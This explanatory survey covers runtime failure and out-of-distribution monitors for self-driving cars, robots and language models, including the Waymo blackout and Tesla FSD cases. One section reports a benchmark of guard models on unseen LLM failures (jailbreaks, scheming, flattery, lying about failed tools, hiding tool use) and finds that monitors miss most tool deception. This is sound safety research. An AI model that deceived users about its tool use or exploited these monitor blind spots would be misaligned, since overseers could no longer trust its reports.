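Keser and colleagues found some connection between unfamiliarity and error. They ran a pixel-labelling network trained on Cityscapes on images of Indian roads, where its average overlap with the correct regions was 43.6%. Discarding the three quarters of images least similar to Cityscapes raised the overlap to only 49.4%.

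### Combining evidence over time

Even a good detector raises too many alarms if it evaluates each frame separately. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a camera that takes 20 frames a second, it would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. Real changes such as rain last for many frames, so a detector can combine evidence from several frames before raising an alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos developed this approach at Vanderbilt and described it in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022). Their detector first converts each score into a p-value. Engineers hold back some familiar images as a calibration set and score them. A new image's p-value is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 20 of 2,000 calibration images look at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is 0.01.

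The detector then combines N p-values in a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each p-value multiplies the total by εp^(ε−1), where ε, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the gambler bets on small p-values. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Starting from 1, the total rises to almost 10 million after ten p-values of 0.01 and falls to about 0.03 after ten of 0.5. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar data, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so large totals are unlikely.

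To avoid choosing ε, Cai and Koutsoukos average over all its possible values:

M = ∫₀¹ Π εpₖ^(ε−1) dε.

They tested two versions of the detector. The first uses a variational autoencoder, which can rebuild the same image in several slightly different ways, and it gets its N p-values from N reconstructions of one frame. A running sum then collects the evidence from successive frames:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ).

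The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold, τ. Subtracting the constant δ at each frame keeps the sum low while conditions are normal. One setting in the experiments uses a δ of 6 and a τ of 156. If log M is about 2 on familiar frames, the sum stays at zero. If log M rises to 16 when heavy rain begins, the sum grows by 10 per frame and crosses the threshold after 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

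The second version trains a network to place familiar images close to a central point and uses each image's squared distance from that point as the score. It combines the p-values of the last N frames into a martingale and raises an alarm when the martingale crosses a threshold, without keeping a separate running sum.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. The network that estimated the distance was trained only on light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 108 runs the rain stayed within that range, and in 92 it gradually exceeded it. In one of the runs with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

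In one set of tests, the detectors raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal runs, depending on the version and its settings, and missed none of the 92 rainy runs. When Cai and Koutsoukos tuned them to raise no false alarms, some settings missed one or two rainy runs. The average delay was 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. At its initial speed of about 27 metres per second, the car would travel 16 to 32 metres in that time. Some delay was unavoidable because the rain increased slowly and images just past the limit looked almost like familiar ones.

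Without the running sum, the first version's martingale values for familiar and unfamiliar frames overlapped by around 32%, which would have caused many false alarms. The theoretical guarantee of a fair game doesn't apply, because reconstructions of one frame aren't independent, and neither are successive frames of one drive. Cai and Koutsoukos instead searched for settings that gave short delays and few false alarms. A detector tuned this way may do worse in types of weather missing from the tuning data.

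The test was also too short to show a low false alarm rate. The paper's example run lasted seven seconds, and if the others were about as long, the 108 normal runs add up to about 13 minutes. By the rule of three, even if there were no false alarms in that time, the result would be consistent with a true rate of about one every four minutes.

The detectors were also tested on real recordings, with cloudy motorway driving as the familiar condition and sunny residential streets as the unfamiliar one. They raised no false alarms in 50 familiar clips and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones, although the two settings are easy to tell apart. The second version took about 2.4 milliseconds per frame. The first took about 65 milliseconds when it made 20 reconstructions, which is too slow for the braking system's 50-millisecond cycle.

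### Watching predictions and movements

A scene can look ordinary while the people in it behave in unfamiliar ways. Hodge and colleagues note that detection must work at several levels, including the interactions between agents. A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go, and can measure its error moments later. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) uses these errors to detect unfamiliar conditions.

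They start from the same kind of running sum, known as CUSUM. If f(e) is the probability density of an error e in familiar conditions and g(e) its density in unfamiliar ones, the sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(eₜ)/f(eₜ)]).

An error that is three times as likely in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones adds about 1.1 to the sum. If the error is instead three times as likely in familiar conditions, it subtracts the same amount, but the sum never falls below zero.

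Guo and Su found that prediction errors in familiar conditions fall into two groups. Predictions are usually accurate on an open motorway and much less so at a busy junction. A single threshold may cause false alarms at the junction if it is strict, or slow reactions on the motorway if it is loose. Their detector estimates which group the latest error belongs to and uses a separate sum and threshold for each group.

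The method raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93 with one prediction model. In the two simulated settings closest to real driving, it shortened the worst-case average delay by 30% and 40% at a similar false alarm level. The gain was only 4% when the errors stayed in one group throughout. The detector took 5.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble.

Those results depend on engineers knowing how errors will be distributed in unfamiliar conditions. When Guo and Su replaced that knowledge with a generic assumption that errors would grow, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895 and the average delay rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4. The false alarm rate barely changed. The researchers also created the unfamiliar cases by altering recorded movements to cause large prediction errors, which favours a detector that looks for such errors. A natural change might make the car's plan dangerous without making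 its predictions much worse.

The AUROC was 0.93, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was only about 11% when averaged over different detection rates, up from 5% with a single threshold. Unfamiliar cases were rare in the test, so even a small false alarm rate produced many more false alarms than real ones.

Some changes do not show up in individual readings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained policy was landing on the Moon, using nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, stuck engines and delayed readings. For noise and missing readings, the best detector had an AUROC above 0.99. For delayed readings, the best reached only 0.70, because each reading was normal but arrived late. The hardest fault to detect affected the spacecraft's motion only when its main engine fired, and the best AUROC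 for that fault was 0.64.

The best detector overall, with an average AUROC of 0.87, used an ensemble differently from the variance score. Its models predicted the spacecraft's next state from its current state and chosen action, and the detector compared those predictions with the actual next state. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.65 and an autoencoder 0.71. Knowing which action the system has taken seems to help, since a sudden turn is suspicious only when it doesn't follow a steering command. These results come from one simple simulator with 20 episodes per fault, so the ranking may not hold for cars.

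Mittag and colleagues also showed that a detector can appear to work because of when faults occur. One detector's scores changed during every landing, whether or not anything was wrong. Because the faults always began a third of the way through, the detector appeared to detect them well. When the researchers compared scores from faulty and normal landings at the same point in the landing, its AUROC fell to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

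### Unfamiliar conversations with language models

Developers often protect a language model with a guard model, a second model that checks conversations and flags unsafe ones. The guard model may fail on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its own training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can flag a conversation because it is unusual, even if the guard model classifies it as safe.

This is hard to test with commercial guard models, because their training data may already include almost any known failure. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on a restricted dataset. They tested it on seven kinds of failure left out of that dataset, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

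They combined the guard model with two detectors. One measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features from those of safe training conversations. The other uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model trained on safe conversations:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)],

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each of the N words or word fragments, given the text before it. The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the detector's score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no unfamiliar examples to set it.

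| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety rules) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
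| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average detection rate rose from 39% to about 45%. For the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure alone, it rose from 31% to about 39%. But nearly all the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. The monitors still missed more than 90% of the cases involving deception about tools or insecure code, which are the failures most relevant to AI agents.

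Perplexity can miss a short anomaly partly because it averages over every word. Suppose a model gives each word in a 1,000-word conversation a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If ten of those words report a failed command as a success, and the model gives each of them a probability of only 0.001, the perplexity rises to just 2.13.

An ensemble of five guard models, with an average detection rate of 37.1%, did no better than one because the five gave highly correlated answers. A larger guard model helped, but in one family of models, the best combination of a small guard model and out-of-distribution detectors matched or beat a guard model 20 times as large without detectors.

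More varied training data had mixed effects. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. The models became better at detecting some kinds, such as scheming and hidden tool use, by more than the similarity between individual test sets seemed to explain. There was little such benefit for most kinds.

Some tests measure whether a monitor catches unsafe conversations, but others measure only whether it notices a change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an alarm that monitors a guard model's scores over time, but its main test mostly replaces harmless messages with harmful ones. The alarm can go off because more messages are harmful, even if the guard model is still classifying them correctly.

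An unfamiliar conversation can also be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut that rate to 7.6%, without reducing the average detection of unsafe conversations. Developers can make this correction only after someone has confirmed that the flagged conversations are safe.

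## Can a monitor predict failure, and what should happen when it does?

The distance detector for language models flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation because the language was unfamiliar. A failure predictor should avoid that mistake because it estimates whether the system is failing or about to fail, regardless of how familiar the input is.

Guérin and colleagues define a perfect monitor as one that raises an alarm exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x), where f(x) is a model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the right answer. The perfect monitor is therefore different for every model, whereas an ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would be the same for a good model and a bad one trained on the same data. Researchers can also test such a monitor without deciding where the training distribution ends, by running the model on labelled examples and counting how many of its errors the monitor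 catches.

In robotics, a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can be poor at predicting failure. In a simulated test by Agia, two robots had to close a box, and they succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from familiar runs flagged all of these successful runs. With familiar boxes, the same detectors had flagged only 2% to 5% of successful runs. A robot's failure may also build up over many movements, so a monitor that scores each image separately can miss it.

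### Sentinel

Agia describes Sentinel, a monitor first tested in 2024 that uses separate detectors for two kinds of failure. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps switching between conflicting plans and may hit something. In a progress failure, it behaves consistently but doesn't complete the task, for instance because it stalls or puts an object in the wrong place.

The detector for erratic failures, STAC, uses the overlap between successive plans. Suppose a robot plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A single disagreement may mean little, because many policies choose at random between equally good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the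 run:

η = D(P₁, Q₂) + D(P₂, Q₃) + …

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of the overlapping movements under plan i, Qᵢ₊₁ is their distribution under the next plan, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold.

To detect progress failures, Sentinel sends the video so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to reply. That delay may be acceptable when a robot has stalled, but it is far too long when an arm is about to hit something.

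On the box task, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. In tests designed to produce progress failures, it caught only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures is a small sample, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

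Sentinel needs no examples of failure, so every failure in these tests was new to it. But most of the failures came from changes in an object's size or position, and Agia notes that the two categories may not cover every kind of failure. Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

STAC did poorly in a later test on newer robot policies. According to figures in *ReAP* by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), it caught 94% of failures on π0, the general-purpose policy from the camera-viewpoint experiment, but also raised alarms in about 78% of successful runs. They were comparing their own monitor with STAC, which they ran without Sentinel's vision-language model.

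### ReAP

A robot about to knock over a mug may look perfectly normal until its arm moves. ReAP tries to raise the alarm before then by estimating what the planned movements will lead to. It has two parts:

1. A detector converts the current camera images into a short list of numbers, z, and then converts z into a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. A predictor takes z and the robot's planned movements and estimates what z will be after the robot carries them out. The detector's scoring step then gives this predicted future a risk score.

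ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Liu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs, labeled only by outcome. The target risk stayed at 0 throughout a successful run and rose steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody had to mark when the failure began.

ReAP was tested on four combinations of policy and task in simulation. These are the alarm rates for each of its parts on two of the policies, at one threshold setting.

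| Alarm from | OpenVLA: 75 failures | OpenVLA: 75 successes | π0: 60 failures | π0: 90 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

The predictor caught 17 OpenVLA failures that the detector missed, so forecasting the result of a movement clearly helped. When the researchers gave the predictor planned movements from a different run, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing would score 50%.

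ReAP's main advantage was that it raised alarms early. In three of the four combinations, at least one rival had higher balanced accuracy, but ReAP led in all four on a measure that also rewards early alarms. For the failures it caught, its first alarm came before the failure began, on average by 8% of the run for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. These figures rely on another AI model's estimate of when each failure began.

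ReAP was less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained it on seven tasks and tested it on three others, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% when it had trained on all ten. It also needed successful runs of the new tasks to set its thresholds. The researchers did not separately test kinds of failure missing from the training data, and a monitor that learns from labelled failures may do worse on those. In their real-robot tests, they recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on, so the results can't show whether the warnings came early enough to help.

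### RoboMonitor

Failures are rare in most robot recordings, and labelling them takes time. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) reduced the labelling by first training their monitor on 25 hours of ordinary recordings. It learned to predict what the cameras would see after a given set of movements, to infer the movements from the change in view, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. They then trained it on 52 or 100 labelled recordings, some with failures, to recognise failure, completion and the current stage of the task.

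In use, RoboMonitor needs only the written instruction and recent camera images, so it can monitor a robot whose control software is inaccessible. By contrast, STAC has to sample plans from the policy, and ReAP needs the planned movements as input.

With 52 labelled recordings, RoboMonitor identified the stage of the task correctly 93% of the time but detected failures poorly. Its average precision, which summarises how well a monitor ranks failures above normal moments, was 46%, compared with 59% for another monitor trained on the same labels. With 100 recordings, RoboMonitor's average precision rose to 72%, compared with 68% for the other monitor. The extra labels evidently improved failure detection more than stage identification.

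Ajith and colleagues also let the monitor's alarms trigger recovery routines prepared in advance. In 40 trials with a real two-armed robot packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. If each failure happened in a different trial and would otherwise have ended it, the robot would have completed only 22 without the monitor. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures and the robot recovered from all 11. Neither set had any false recovery triggers, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a rate of one in every 13 trials.

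RoboMonitor's labelled training data covered both tasks, and the paper reports no test on new kinds of failure. A recovery routine can help only with problems someone has prepared for.

### Setting the threshold

A monitor's score is useful only with a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from successful runs:

1. Record n successful runs and note the highest score in each.
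2. Choose a target false alarm rate, α.
3. Sort the n scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 successful runs and a 5% false-alarm target, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The highest score from a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

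The calculation uses each run's highest score because one false alarm at any moment can interrupt the run. If engineers instead set a separate threshold for each of 100 moments, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the scores were independent, 99.4% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. Real scores at neighbouring moments tend to be similar, so the true figure would be lower.

The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With one particular set of 99, the actual rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. A smaller set may not be able to guarantee 5% at all. With ten runs, the formula sets the threshold at the 11th smallest score, which doesn't exist. Using the highest of the ten scores instead guarantees only a rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Sentinel's chair test used ten calibration runs, so it could not have had a 5% guarantee.

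The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because it is calculated without any failed runs. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the 5% target but catch only 5% of failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs. Future failures would also have to resemble those runs, which engineers can't assume about an unforeseen hazard.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions shift, because a new run is not exchangeable with the old ones. If rain raises the scores of successful runs, far more than 5% of them may cross the threshold. Unfamiliar boxes had this effect on the image-comparison detectors in the box task, raising their false alarm rate from at most 5% to 100%. STAC's rate barely changed on the same boxes, at about 7%, which is encouraging but not guaranteed by the calibration.

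Combining alarms weakens the guarantee too. If two monitors each have a false alarm rate of at most α, their combined rate can be as high as 2α. In the results above, ReAP's two parts each had a target of 15%, and together they raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs (28%), but in only 3 of 90 for π0. Liu and colleagues treat α as a setting to check by experiment, because their version of the method doesn't guarantee the false alarm rate for a limited number of runs.

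### Choosing a fallback

An alarm helps only if the system can do something safer in the time left. If a monitor takes one second to raise an alarm, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it travels another 19 metres before it stops. At half the speed, the total falls from 34 metres to 12. Slowing down at the first sign of trouble therefore gives the monitor more time to resolve an uncertain case, and a false alarm causes only a small delay.

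In some situations, a system cannot stop safely. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in greater danger than one that keeps going. A drone can only stop by landing or by hovering until its battery runs out. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that handing control to a human driver can also be hazardous when there is little time to react, as the takeover experiments showed. Engineers therefore have to plan the fallback before the monitor raises an alarm, for example by keeping a car off a crossing until there is room on the far side.

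The Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller instead of stopping the system altogether. It has three parts: a capable but unproven controller, a simple controller whose safety engineers have verified, and a switch that decides which one is in charge. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If the simple controller brakes at a rate a, and the switch checks the situation every Δ seconds, a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle must switch when the gap d satisfies

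d < vΔ + v²/(2a).

With a check every 0.1 seconds, the car above must switch controllers about 20 metres from the obstacle. It then avoids the obstacle whatever the learned controller was about to do. Neural Simplex applies the same design to neural network controllers.

This guarantee depends on measuring the gap correctly. If a learned vision model misses a stopped car, the switch never triggers. Ferreira and colleagues say that for complex systems, it is often hard to build a simple controller that doesn't also rely on machine learning to interpret its surroundings. Radar can measure the distance to a stopped car without a neural network, but no equally simple sensor can determine whether a flooded road is passable.

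Smaller fallbacks can repair the perception itself. A system can use a backup sensor, or give a less specific answer when it is unsure of the exact one, such as "vehicle" when it can't tell whether something is a car or a truck. A single label such as "obstacle" might have helped the Uber software in Tempe keep track of where the woman was going.

A company can also restrict where the whole fleet operates, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. Individual cars then don't have to react quickly, but someone has to anticipate the problem. In November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco only after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

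Finally, a car can ask a remote person for help. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a Waymo car that can't determine how to proceed automatically contacts a remote team, whose members give advice but don't take control. The car has to wait for the answer, so it needs a safe place to wait, and the remote team needs enough staff to reply.

### The San Francisco power cut

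On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that they could go, and these requests came in faster than the staff could answer.

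According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. If 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, the team can answer 40 a minute. At 20 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting. A new request then takes seven and a half minutes to reach someone. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has for each car, so its spare capacity is unknown.

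Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

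Even a small share of unresolved stops caused serious trouble. SFCTA says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. In January, Waymo had told the regulator that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

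Fortune (2025) reported similar scenes, with some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and five crowded around one traffic light. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

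Stopping to check is a sensible fallback for one uncertain car. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked during smaller outages. But the fallback relied on cars needing help at different times, and the power cut made many of them need it at once. Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

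Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in cars' requests for help at dark traffic lights, which should let it respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to check with remote staff at those lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This avoids many of the requests during a power cut, but it also removes a human check at intersections where other drivers may behave unpredictably.

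A blackout map is little help when many cars get stuck for another reason. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The cars stuck in November's floods caused traffic jams too. Remote advice can't move a car that has no charge or is stuck in floodwater, so the company also needs people who can reach the cars and move them.

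## Why do monitors miss failures and raise false alarms?

Many of the Waymo cars' stops in the San Francisco power cut may have been unnecessary, since the cars usually drove on by themselves. A monitor can also miss a real failure. With a given detector, engineers can make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace its cameras and radar with cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

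On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in poor visibility was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

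By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

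NHTSA then began a more detailed stage of its investigation, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, and added six recent incidents. Tesla concluded that the updated monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have helped only if the driver had responded in time. NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one. In March, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

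In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The agency wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, but the public documents don't show which alerts each driver received.

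NHTSA also asked Tesla to justify some of its advertising. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and Tesla had posted that FSD could drive in whiteouts. A driver who believed this would have less reason to take over in fog. NHTSA hasn't shown that the drivers in these crashes had read such claims.

Tesla defends FSD by arguing that its safety depends on the driver and the car together. In *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, the company says that drivers remain fully responsible for watching the road. The car monitors their attention, gives escalating warnings and eventually stops if they don't respond. Tesla reports that cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, depending on the type of road.

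Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, lighting or traffic. Drivers may switch FSD off when they can't see well, so some of the most dangerous miles would be counted as manual driving. FSD could also be safer than a human driver on average but worse in dust.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, so there may have been more than the nine counted. An investigation that starts from crashes also leaves out every occasion when the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver slowed down. If the monitor warned in time in 990 of 1,000 dangerous encounters, and every warned driver avoided a crash, investigators who looked only at crashes would see only the monitor's failures. The nine crashes therefore show that the monitor can fail in ordinary bad visibility, but investigators can't tell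 from them how often it does.

Some of the missing figures may exist. NHTSA asked Tesla how many correct detections, false alarms and misses the monitor produced on Tesla's test data. Tesla had until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about individual crashes and driver alerts, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The answers may not become public. In 2025 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep all of an earlier response confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists. As of early December 2026, no reply to the July letter and no decision by NHTSA appears to be publicly available.

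### Why most alarms about rare conditions are false

Even a good monitor can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Let b be the base rate, the share of minutes in which conditions are unfamiliar. If D is the monitor's detection rate and F its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = bD / [bD + (1 − b)F].

Suppose 1 minute of driving in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar minutes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In 10,000 minutes, it will raise about 100 false alarms and 0.95 correct ones, so about one alarm in 106 is correct. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get a false alarm roughly every other day and a correct one about twice a year.

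An alarm that correctly detects unfamiliar conditions may still look false to the driver, because the system can often cope with them. For example, if FSD made a dangerous mistake in one in ten unfamiliar minutes, only about one alarm in 1,060 would come in a minute when the driver had to step in because of such a mistake.

The base rate varies with conditions. When thick fog is forecast, perhaps 1 minute in 10 is unfamiliar, and 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Engineers can therefore lower the alarm threshold when a weather report or a warning from another car makes trouble more likely, and raise it on a clear day. This helps least with the strangest conditions, because forecasts can't cover what nobody has foreseen.

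### What people do after false alarms

People adjust how often they respond to an alarm according to how often it is right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task to do while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be genuine. If drivers did the same with an alarm that was right once in 106 times, they would ignore it almost every time. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't test alarms that unreliable.

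False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students perform a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for system failures. An aid that often raised false alarms hurt overall performance more than one that often missed failures. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid became less willing to act on its alarms and to rely on it when no alarm sounded. Those with the aid that missed failures also relied on it less when no alarm sounded, but they mostly still responded to its alarms.

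Operators may switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. In 1997 Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. The airport had equipment to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over most of the area because of nuisance alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the equipment would otherwise have given about a minute's warning. The board mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach and named the disabled equipment as a contributing factor.

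Drivers also turn off some warnings. Reagan and colleagues (2018) inspected cars brought to dealerships and found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them, but lane-keeping systems in only 51%. Lane systems tend to give more warnings that drivers consider unnecessary, but the settings alone don't show why drivers turned them off.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no evidence that air traffic controllers at US centres with more false alerts ignored genuine ones or responded to them more slowly. They analysed 495 alerts about possible collisions, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did leave more alerts unanswered overall. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

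The setting probably explains much of the difference. A controller can look at the radar display and judge in seconds whether two aircraft are in danger, and the alerts were right more than half the time. A driver who gets a "degraded" message when the road looks clear can't see the camera images, so each false alarm gives them less reason to believe the next one.

### Fewer false alarms mean more misses

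Engineers can cut false alarms by raising the threshold. If scores for familiar and unfamiliar minutes follow two bell curves of equal width, these are the options for the monitor above.

| False alarm rate | Average driving time between false alarms | Detection rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 95% | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 17 hours | 81% | 1 in 13 |
| 0.01% | 167 hours | 60% | 3 in 8 |

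At the strictest setting, a driver would find the alarm far more believable, but the monitor would miss 40% of the minutes driven in unfamiliar conditions instead of 5%.

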